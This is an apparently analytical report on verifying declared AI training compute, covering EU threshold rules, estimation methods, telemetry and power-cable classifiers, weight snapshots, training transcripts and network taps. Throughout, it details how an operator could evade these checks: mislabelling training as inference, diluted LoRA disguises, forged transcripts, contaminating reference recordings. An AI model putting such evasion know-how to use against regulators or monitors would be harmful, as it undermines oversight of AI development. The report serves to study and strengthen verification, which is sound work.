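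For job A, the margin runs from 4.2×10^24 to 7.8×10^24 FLOP. The upper end equals about five more days of training on the whole site. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty and doesn't entitle a provider to pick the lowest defensible number, but a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a provider had done so. If a provider reported a run of 1.01×10^25 FLOP as 7.8×10^24, the error would be within the margin and the model would appear below the threshold.

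Under the stricter reporting that Erben and colleagues propose, every provider would submit both estimates, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) would determine whether the model crossed the threshold. Halving one estimate would lower the mean by only 29%, and the mismatch between the two estimates would be visible.

### Why honest figures differ

Job A's chips may have executed a third more than 6×10^24 operations even if the operator reported truthfully. In the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so a developer can discard them and have the chips recompute them when the backward pass reaches that layer. If the program does this for every layer, it in effect runs a second forward pass, which raises the computation per parameter per token from 6 FLOP to 8 and the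 total from 6×10^24 to 8×10^24. The model formula still gives 6×10^24, which is the right figure to report under the Commission's rules.

Utilisation over the 17.4 days would be 53% if it counted every operation the chips executed, while model FLOP utilisation would stay at 40%. An operator and a verifier who used different definitions could therefore disagree by a third even if both described the run accurately. Many programs recompute only some of the activations, so the true count can be anywhere between 6 and 8 operations per parameter per token.

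Number formats can cause a larger error. Halving the number of bits used for each number typically doubles a chip's peak rate. The example's peak of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, which Erben and colleagues described in 2025 as the industry standard, with 8-bit training showing promise. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips would peak at about 2×10^15. At 40% utilisation they would perform 1.2×10^25 FLOP in 17.4 days, which is above the EU threshold, but a verifier who assumed 16 bits would calculate only half that amount. Programs often mix formats, so the estimate needs the right peak rate for each phase. If the records do not allow this, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format, which would overstate the computation rather than understate it.

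Some experimental models use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the model formula could then fall as low as 0.16, which would put a model of job A's size at 1.6×10^23 FLOP. But they derive this factor from the energy the operations use, and an addition still counts as one operation even if it uses a thirty-eighth of the energy of a multiplication. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their own advice to count the operations performed, and with the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally.

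Chips also repeat work after a failure. A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and after a crash it resumes from the last one and repeats the steps since then. According to Erben and colleagues, failures occurred about every three hours in the training of Llama 3, and a site with 100,000 chips can expect one about every half hour. The loss is usually small. They put it at about 1% of utilisation for Llama 3, which would be about four hours on job A.

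A run that fails altogether wastes more computation, because the developer may have to go back several days or start again. The Commission's guidelines do not mention crashed or abandoned attempts at the main run. Training steps that did not affect the final weights arguably did not contribute to the model's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the final run.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The models came from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on AI training. On average, the two estimates for a model differed by a factor of about 1.4. If a provider reported the lower of two estimates that far apart, the higher one would be outside the Commission's 30% margin.

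### How the gap can hide work

Suppose the operator claims that job A recomputed all its activations, when it recomputed none. The verifier finds that the chips were busy enough to perform 8×10^24 FLOP, and that the model accounts for 6×10^24. The claimed recomputation would explain the difference. But those 2×10^24 FLOP could have trained a second model with 50 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens. That is 20 times the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose.

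The operator could also hide the extra training in June without inventing an inference job, by declaring that job A took the whole month at 23% utilisation. That is low but within the usual range, and both formulas would give 6×10^24 FLOP when the model had received 1.04×10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest treating estimates more than ten times apart as evidence of non-compliance. A tenfold gap is hard to explain innocently, but a regulator that waited for one would miss both of these cases.

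Several records narrow the gap. The training code and its settings show whether the program recomputes activations and which number formats it uses. Fault logs and checkpoint times show how much work the chips repeated. A verifier can also time the declared program for a few minutes on the same chips. If the program processes 6.7 million tokens per second, 10 trillion tokens take about 17 days, and an operator whose job ran for a month has to explain the extra time.

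An operator might declare deliberately slow code and run a faster version, which would free time for other work. The verifier therefore needs to know how efficiently a good engineer could run the declared job on that hardware. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the same uncertainty affects compute accounting, which sums all the jobs at a site.

Erben and colleagues point out that energy use can provide a third estimate, because it indicates how long the chips were working. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of servers and cooling, job A uses about 4.2 gigawatt-hours and a full month of training uses 7.2. The energy figure in the EU's technical documentation is weak evidence, though, because the provider can give a single estimated total for the whole run.

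The level of detail also matters for the other records. Erben and colleagues consider individual logs from 100,000 chips too unwieldy to submit, and would accept average participation and utilisation plus the total running time. That is reasonable for routine filings, but an average over 17 days would hide two days of different work, so the operator should at least have to keep the detailed logs in case the verifier asks for them.

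These checks help little if the operator falsifies every input consistently. For example, if the operator declares 6.7 trillion tokens and a utilisation of 27% for job A, both methods give 4×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own estimates cannot detect such fraud. The verifier needs at least one input that the operator did not supply or can no longer change, such as the cloud provider's record of chip hours or a commitment to the training data made during the run.

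### Leaving out part of the work

An operator can calculate every figure correctly and still declare too little computation by leaving out some of the work that went into the model. The EU rules forbid some of these omissions and permit others.

| Work left out | EU rule | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, such as fine-tuning | counts | later checkpoints; logs of jobs that loaded and changed the weights |
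| Generating non-public training data | counts, including rejected samples | origin of each data set; logs of the model that generated it |
| Generating public training data | need not count | origin and publication date of the data |
| Discarded experimental runs | need not count if only people learned from them | list of all runs, with the weights each started from |
| Earlier training of weights that the model was built on | counts | first checkpoint of the declared run |
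| Training the parent model in distillation | need not count | source of the outputs that the model learned to imitate |

Leaving out post-training changes the total computation much more for some models than for others. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% of the computation used for pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, they estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the total. The guidelines treat any later training by the same provider, before or after release, as part of the same model's life, so the operator of the invented site could not defend the disguised training in job B by calling it a separate project.

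Generating training data can be the largest part of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a single move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP of search, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, roughly 540 times less. Counting only parameter updates would have left out almost all of this computation. The same problem arises with language models that learn from their own attempts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100.

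This is a problem for job B even if its label is true. Generating training data consists of forward passes, so it is technically inference. If the operator used job B's 4.4×10^24 FLOP to generate private data and then trained the same model on it, those FLOP would count towards the model's training compute and take the total past 10^25. A verifier who confirmed that the job was inference would still have to find out what happened to the output.

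Public generated data is exempt because nobody can reliably tell it from other text on the internet. The exemption also means a provider could publish its generated data and leave the computation used to produce it out of the count. The guidelines set no deadline for publishing the data. Few developers would give away valuable data only to lower a reported figure, but one just above the threshold might.

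An operator could also disguise part of a training run as a discarded experiment, by training a model for a week and then starting the official run from the resulting weights. Under the guidelines, that week still counts, because the total includes the training behind any weights that a provider uses as a starting point or merges into the model. The first checkpoint of the official run would reveal the earlier training, because it would predict text better than a model with random weights, which does about as badly as guessing.

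For models assembled from existing ones, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component by default. They admit that a provider could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule avoids this by including the training of all the combined weights, but it sometimes overstates what the combination can do.

Under a separate Commission test, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For job A's model, that threshold would be 2×10^24 FLOP. A verifier would need the original developer's compute figure to apply the test. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose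 models.

Distillation is the largest omission that the rules permit in a declared compute figure. A small model can learn a good deal from a parent model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still be far below the threshold. Its provider would report a correct figure, but the regulator could infer little from it about the model's abilities and would have to rely on testing.

### Estimates by outsiders

Few developers publish their training compute, and those that do seldom explain how they calculated it. Outsiders often have to guess some of the inputs, but an earlier comparison cited by Erben and colleagues found that even then the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A twofold difference between a developer's figure and an outside estimate is therefore weak evidence that the declaration is false.

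The Commission faced the same difficulty when it estimated the training compute of eight unnamed small models to set its 10^23 criterion. For two models, it used published chip hours and assumed 50% utilisation. One had used 370,000 H100 hours, which gave an estimate of 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the estimate would have been about 4×10^23. Both figures are well above the criterion, so the assumption did not affect the result, but for a model near a threshold, it would determine which side the estimate fell on.

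The finished model also provides evidence. A model's error in predicting text falls predictably as pre-training computation increases, and this error is related to its scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators work backwards from the scores and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. Regulators can do this without access to the developer's records. However, better data and training methods can raise scores just as undeclared computation does. In one case they cite, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used only about 2% of its original computation. A surprisingly good score would therefore justify a request for the training logs, but it would be too weak as evidence to justify a fine.

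## Checking the declared kind of work from telemetry and power draw

Counting operations cannot expose the false version of job B, because the operator declared the right number of operations but mislabeled them as inference. To check the kind of work, a verifier has to look at how the chips behaved while running it. Several studies from 2026 tested this using the chip's telemetry or the current in its power cable, neither of which directly reveals anything about the model's weights or data.

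### The trace that training leaves

The phases of a training step load a chip differently. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of dense arithmetic. During the weight update, the chip does little arithmetic on each weight but has to fetch and store all of them, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs, and power draw drops briefly. This pattern repeats with each batch. Inference has neither a backward pass nor a weight update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update was the most recognisable part of training.

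Training spread over many chips adds a slower cycle to the power draw. The chips have to exchange results before they can update the weights, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* puts this cycle at about one second, slow enough for a meter on a building's supply to track.

Some inference resembles training. During prefill, when a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once and is as busy with arithmetic as in a training run's forward pass. During decode, when the model writes its answer token by token, memory is the bottleneck. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the number of operations per byte fetched from memory could alone separate training from other work. Of 286 set-ups that did no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A verifier therefore needs to know how the readings change over time.

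### From readings to a label

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. Here it first cuts a recording into windows of a few seconds and calculates features for each window. Features are numbers that measure, for example, how much the power varied or how regularly a pattern repeated.

The studies mostly use a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window's features and then labels the window. The trees are built from different random samples of the examples, so they make different mistakes, and the share of trees that label a window "training" serves as its score. The verifier sets a threshold, and windows that score above it count as training. A lower threshold catches more hidden training but also wrongly flags more honestly declared work.

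Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, use one forest to separate AI work from other work and another to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari's second forest isn't given the absolute levels of power and memory use, so an operator can't pass training off as inference simply by holding those levels at values typical of inference.

### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. They collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to current data-centre chips. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised as something else.

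Over the whole collection, the classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It missed about 1% of training windows and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. When the classifier learned from eight GPU models and was tested on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%, whichever model was left out. A regulator might therefore not need a new classifier for each new chip.

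The 98.2% includes disguises of kinds that the classifier had already seen, though Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote it as the average for unseen ones. To measure performance on new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing ways to hide training and then retraining the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise. They then tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 92.2% across all 20 families and 95.2% across the 18 invented without access to the classifier's inner workings. The other two were among the hardest, with accuracies of 43% and 87%.

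An operator with a copy of the classifier can test a disguise before using it, so a regulator would want to keep the classifier secret. Secrecy is awkward in a treaty because the inspected state will want to know how it is being judged. The same researchers also invented all 20 families, so a determined operator may think of a disguise less closely related to them than the "unseen" families are to the rest.

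Disguises that spread training over several chips were easier to detect. The classifier recognised at least 99.6% of them, even when it had not seen the family before, apparently because communication between the chips leaves an additional pattern. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the tests used at most eight chips in one machine, and job B would run on 10,000.

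False flags on honest work are a problem at that scale. If job B really were inference and 3.06% of windows gave a false flag, about 306 of the 10,000 chips would be flagged every 30 seconds, which adds up to about 37,000 flags an hour. The verifier could raise the threshold, though it would then miss more training, or it could require many flagged windows before acting.

Performance counters give more detailed readings by recording events inside the chip, such as the number of instructions of each type. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check which model a chip is running. Its published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) relies on Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for diagnosing slow programs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters, but collecting them makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. At that rate, a verifier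 could profile a few minutes of job B, but not all 12.6 days. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings cause no measurable slowdown. The two methods' accuracy figures are not comparable, because telling one model from another is a different task from telling training from inference.

### A probe on the power cable

The operator's software reads the chip's telemetry and could report invented numbers or replay readings from an earlier permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured from outside, clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The verifier would own the probe, and the operator's software could affect its readings only by changing what the chip did.

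The researchers sampled the current 10 million times a second for five seconds per recording. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. The classifier distinguished inference, training and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Sampling this fast was largely unnecessary, because nearly all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. At about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%.

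Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways: breaking up the weight update, slowing the chip down, mixing training with decoy inference, and mixing low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with decoy inference. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so its updates are short. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected each of the first three at least 99% of the time, but detected LoRA mixed with decoy inference only 48–88% of the time, because the update filled about 1% of the recording and hardly changed features calculated over the full five seconds.

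Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the update directly. If the classifier has labelled a recording as inference but the current contains a brief, deep dip made up mostly of low frequencies, the rule changes the label to training. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others. They also wrote the rule after seeing how this disguise worked, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule would detect a new one.

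The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. If training at the invented site slowed by that much from 18 June, the model would have received between 7.3×10^24 and 9.1×10^24 FLOP by the end of the month. It would cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP between 4 and 26 July instead of on 29 June. A detector can therefore slow the operator down even if it misses the disguise. The financial penalty may be smaller than the delay, though, because an operator with real customers could use their paid requests as the decoy inference.

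Diluted LoRA was also the hardest case in Rahman and Tajdari's study, where detection fell to 43%. LoRA changes so few weights that it is a poor way to continue training job A's model on another 7 trillion tokens. It would more plausibly be used to adapt a finished model to a prohibited task. That takes much less computation, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not catch it anyway.

### Testing the work against its declaration

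Both classifiers are built to recognise training. Kimpson instead tested learning what the declared work looks like and flagging everything else. The operator declared job B as inference, so for this method the verifier needs recordings of that inference and of idle chips, but no examples of training or disguised training.

The method, called an isolation forest, builds trees that split the recorded windows at random values of random features until each window is alone. A window unlike the others is separated after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The verifier then uses the forest to score more recordings of declared work and sets the threshold so that 95% of those windows score below it.

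Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. On a separate test day, a program hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes that could be scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for those that set off a new alarm. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

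The test covered one way of hiding, in which the chip switches between training and inference. Kimpson also recorded training and inference running side by side as two programs, and the method flagged every window, but those recordings were part of the data used to develop it. The best-hidden run's lowest score was only 0.017 above the highest plausible value for the threshold, on a scale where declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68. Diluted LoRA, the most effective disguise in the other two studies, was not tested.

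| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | nine from the chip, once a second | current, 10 million times a second | current, 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | nine GPU models, up to eight chips together | one H200 | one H200 |
| Examples needed | training, inference, other work, disguises | training, inference, other work, disguises | declared work only |
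| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | 188 of 188 hidden episodes |
| Diluted LoRA, unseen | 43% | 48–88%; at least 98% with the added rule | not tested |
| Meaning of an alarm | training | training | work that was not declared | 

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor is less informative than one from a classifier. It was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged a run that performed every step of training but discarded every update. A verifier would have to treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate. But the rule behind it is easier to defend, because an operator who runs anything undeclared, whether training or a physics simulation, has departed from the declaration.

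Classifiers have trouble with honest work that was not in their training data. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's method, fitted to their recordings, on his own recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three runs. A verifier could not have predicted from either version which mistake to expect. A classifier that Kimpson trained on recordings from the monitored chip, including examples of the declared work, did nearly as well as the isolation forest. Much of his method's advantage may therefore come from having recordings of the monitored chip doing the declared work.

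The method needs recordings of every declared workload, which makes it harder to use at a busy site. Kimpson's declaration covered one model in three states: reading prompts (prefill), writing answers and idle. When he left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. A company that serves dozens of models would need recordings of all of them, and new ones whenever it changed its software. No one has yet tested how the recording work grows as the declaration gets longer.

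### False readings and false references

Each method depends on something the operator might corrupt. Methods that use built-in telemetry depend on its readings, which Rahman and Tajdari assume the hardware protects.

An independent power meter can at least make telemetry harder to forge, because the forged readings would have to agree with the electricity entering the building. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's. During ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. Some disguises also kept the computer's main processor busy, which raised the power used outside the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. Only the plug's readings included this power.

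An external probe avoids forged readings but creates practical problems. The verifier needs physical access, and someone has to ensure that nobody moves or bypasses the probe. The probe can also miss current that reaches the chip by another route, as Kimpson's did with whatever the H200 drew through its slot on the circuit board. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per sample, 10,000 probes would produce about 4 gigabytes a second, so the verifier would have to reduce the data to features on site.

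The weakest point of Kimpson's method is the reference, because a little hidden training is enough to spoil it. If the recordings used to set the threshold include training, the threshold rises. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the original 340 (about 28 minutes) reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero. Including training in the recordings from which the forest learns what is normal has a similar effect. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged an ordinary full training run. The declared work did not set off more alarms in either case.

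Honest mistakes can have the same effect. If idle time is missing from the recordings used to train the forest but present in those used to set the threshold, the threshold rises to allow for it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes in that configuration. If idle time is missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor raises an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip is idle, so someone will notice.

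Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, repeat it on several days and then test the monitor with known training. Repetition is necessary because the signal drifts. With references from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The test training has to resemble the best disguises, because an easier test can miss contamination of the threshold recordings. After such contamination, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run entirely.

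None of the three studies tested conditions close to those at a frontier site. Two used a single chip, and all three used much smaller models than the largest developers train. Rahman and Tajdari wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, and did not try low-level programs that control the chip more closely. They tested only Nvidia hardware, although Google and Amazon run much of their AI on their own chips. Their inference examples did not include a service answering many users at once, which is what job B is declared to be. Even a correct "inference" label does not rule out training, because a model that learns from its own attempts spends much of its training generating text, and the chip runs that work as inference.

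### Whether the extra energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will be the hardest thing for an operator to disguise, because the additional arithmetic for each token uses energy and an operator cannot avoid it without giving up the weight update. They suggest that detectors may rely more on energy use as operators learn to disguise everything else.

The claim explicitly applies only when the number of tokens is the same. Job B's 4.4×10^24 FLOP would cover 22 trillion tokens of inference or about 7 trillion of training, and the energy could be roughly the same either way. A verifier who knew that the chips had processed only 7 trillion tokens could ask why they used more energy than inference would need. But the operator supplies the token count, and an operator hiding training would declare 22 trillion.

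A trustworthy count would have to come from somewhere else, such as a network tap on the site's outside connection. At about four bytes of text per token, 22 trillion tokens is about 88 terabytes over the 12.6 days. If much less than that had crossed the connection, the declaration would be hard to believe. The expected amount of traffic would be weaker evidence that the declaration is true, because the operator could send itself requests.

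Energy is also a poor measure of how many operations took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied by a factor of about 25. The number format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied accounted for a factor of almost two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Because an operator chooses the format and the values, it can do the declared work with little energy, let the verifier assume that the work took more, and use the difference for other work.

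They express the result as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at its peak in the declared format. The calculation allows the verifier to confirm that the declared work ran in its declared format. The upper limit is then 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a shorter and faster format. This assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. They therefore also built an actual example, in which a cheating run used the same energy as an honest one and hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Scaled up to the invented site for the 12.6 days of job B, 0.41 is about 4.5×10^24 FLOP, or as much as the whole of job B. (The scaling is only illustrative, because their formula covers one chip and a site has many ways of dividing its work.)

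The upper limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method yet provides. It falls to 0.059 if the hidden work must also resemble the two measured pieces of a real language model and the chip cannot have started cold. Much of the original 1.16 came from assuming that hidden work uses only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which trains nothing, so the lower figures are in some ways more realistic. Even 0.059 would leave room for about 6×10^23 hidden FLOP during job B, six times the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models.

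So the extra energy is real, but a total on an electricity meter does not reveal it. In the three studies, training was recognizable mainly by its pattern over time, and an operator can distort that pattern if it accepts slower training.

### Alarms at a site with 10,000 chips

If every chip at the invented site had its own monitor with a rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, no inspectorate could investigate each alarm individually. There would be about 1,140 false alarms an hour, or some 345,000 while job B ran, assuming the alarms were independent.

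The false-alarm rate is barely known because it rests on a single event. By the usual statistics for rare events, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 29 to 6,300 an hour across the site. That alarm came during idle time, which made up 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson's monitor ran on declared inference for less than half an hour and raised no alarm, which puts the upper limit for that kind of work at 6.3 an hour per chip, or 63,000 across a site that is busy answering customers. Prefill did not occur on the test day. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate for an honest job B would be negligible or unmanageable. A few hundred hours of recorded inference would settle much of that question.

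Pooling alarms across chips could help a great deal. Suppose a false alarm lasts ten seconds. At 1,140 false alarms an hour, about three chips would be in alarm at any moment, and if the alarms were independent, there would almost never be 20. A hidden run on the whole site would set off thousands at once. The verifier could wait to investigate until at least 100 chips were in alarm at once. This would sacrifice little, because 100 chips training throughout job B would perform about 4.4×10^22 FLOP, less than half of the Commission's 10^23.

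The calculation holds only if false alarms are independent, and at a real site they often would not be. A software update or a sudden rush of customers would change the work on thousands of chips at once, and all their monitors might raise alarms. The verifier would then have fewer incidents to examine, but each would look like a large hidden run. Nobody has measured how alarms on neighbouring chips are related, since each of the two probe studies had only one chip.

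Evidence can also accumulate over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated a single meter measuring a whole facility's power draw and a program that tracked the roughly one-second rhythm of training, even as that rhythm sped up and slowed down. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid 73% of five-minute windows. To judge a whole day, the program gave each window a factor, above 1 if it looked suspicious and below 1 if not, and multiplied the factors. It raised an alarm once the product passed 1,000, which an honest site has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching. After a day it had caught 87% of the disguised runs, and watching for longer would not have caught most of the others.

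That disguise did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each token. In a small experiment, it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, the operator's 4.4×10^24 FLOP of hidden training would achieve about as much as 2.3×10^24 FLOP of undisguised training, although the full amount would still count towards the EU threshold. All the power traces in the study came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. A real site would also have innocent sources of similar rhythms in power draw, such as a scientific program that repeats the same loop every second or a control system that keeps overshooting and correcting.

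## Recording a job and running parts of it again

Power readings can expose training that an operator declared as inference, but they don't identify the model or the data. To check the declared model and data, a verifier can rerun part of the job and compare the result with the recorded one. This is the strongest check available for declared work because it tests the record against the computation that supposedly produced it.

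The check has five steps. While the job runs, a device or program records evidence of it. The operator then commits to the record by handing over a cryptographic hash of it. Later, the verifier picks parts of the record at random, trusted computers run those parts again, and the verifier learns whether the outputs match the record. The operator must commit before the samples are chosen, because an operator that knew the samples in advance could falsify everything else.

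### Snapshots of the weights

In Shavit's 2023 design, the evidence comes from the chips' memory. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds only part of them. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work, copy those weights to the operator's storage and log a fingerprint of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in other weights beforehand. An inspector could later read the fingerprint and ask the operator for the matching copy.

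For job B, the snapshots would directly test the label. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so every snapshot from after 18 June should match the final weights of job A. If training had continued, the snapshots would differ from those weights and from each other. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, a randomly chosen chip would have a 72% chance of holding at least one snapshot from job B's 12.6 days. An inspector who picked three chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

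Searching a larger stockpile takes more inspections. Shavit considers a training run of 10^25 FLOP somewhere among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of finding it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to carry out about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

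The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish a chip training a model from one simulating the climate. He therefore expected some chips to remain exempt, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor.

### Training transcripts

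A snapshot from job A proves which weights were in memory, but not how they were produced. To establish that, Shavit would have the operator keep a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in the order the chips processed them, and checkpoints of the whole model at regular intervals. The verifier would then test whether following the transcript produces the weights in the snapshot. Repeating all of job A would occupy the site for another 17 days, so the verifier would repeat only short stretches.

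*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for two other purposes, which were to let a model's owner prove they had trained it and to let a developer check work done on strangers' computers. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. Because hardware introduces small numerical differences, the two sets of weights only have to agree within a tolerance. Jia and colleagues argue that a thief who had only the finished model would find it hard to fabricate a series of checkpoints leading to it, because working backwards takes at least as much computation as training.

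Repeating even a short stretch of a large run takes a lot of chip time. If the operator saved a checkpoint every hour, job A would have 417 stretches, and repeating one of them on 100 chips of the same type would take 100 hours. With a checkpoint every minute, repeating a stretch would take 100 minutes, but the operator would have to store 25,000 checkpoints. The weights alone would take up 5 petabytes at two bytes per parameter. The verifier also needs the running averages that most training programs keep for each weight, which take up even more space.

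To protect the secrets in the transcript, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster with no outside connection, like the one in Baker and colleagues' framework. The operator would at first report only fingerprints of the transcript. At the inspection, the operator would load the originals into the cluster, which would check them against the fingerprints, rerun the chosen stretches and report whether the results matched.

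### Forged transcripts

Shavit reports that researchers have since forged transcripts that pass Jia and colleagues' original checks. Any tolerance in the checks leaves a forger some room, and repeating only some stretches of the training leaves more. An operator hiding a training run is also better placed than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind, because it has the true transcript to start from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training itself.

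Shavit suggests several countermeasures. One requires every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can then recreate the starting weights, so the operator cannot present a partly trained model as untrained or report one long run as several short ones. Another has the operator commit to the settings and the order of the data before training begins. At that point the operator does not know which weights the firmware will record, so it cannot fit a false transcript to them. This second measure does not work when the training data are produced during the run, as when a model learns from its own attempts.

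The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, much as nuclear inspectors do, so that the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests for such transcripts in 2023, calling their approach proof-of-training-data. One test uses the fact that a model briefly predicts data better just after training on it, so a checkpoint carries traces of the latest batches. They reported that their tests caught all the forgeries then known, but new ones might still pass, and Shavit wrote that the field still lacked a method with a proof of security.

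### One request through a monitored site

A more recent design captures the traffic into and out of the chips. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, describes it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The system is for two rival states, neither of which trusts chips supplied by the other. Cankaya presents it as a working draft that he wants others to criticise. It builds on the traffic fingerprints that he and his colleagues proposed earlier.

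Suppose a customer asks the assistant to summarise a contract during job B. The request enters a group of chips over a cable with a network tap, and the summary leaves over the same cable. The tap copies everything that passes, including file transfers and other customers' requests, and calculates a fingerprint for each bundle of data packets. It doesn't distinguish the request from other traffic. Its circuits are fixed and do very little, which makes them easier to check and harder to hack.

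The fingerprints travel to the verifier over an optical fibre with a splitter, so the operator sees exactly what the verifier receives. The operator computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends out nothing else. It also retransmits the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The operator keeps the contract and the summary in the data centre and writes a manifest that lists which fingerprints belong to which piece of work.

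Weeks later, the verifier may pick the fingerprints that cover this request. The operator then has to load the original traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details of the run onto computers in a closed-off room in the data centre. The room has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set reassembles the request from the packets, compares it with the manifest and the fingerprints, and runs the model on the contract again. It can also screen the content for forbidden uses.

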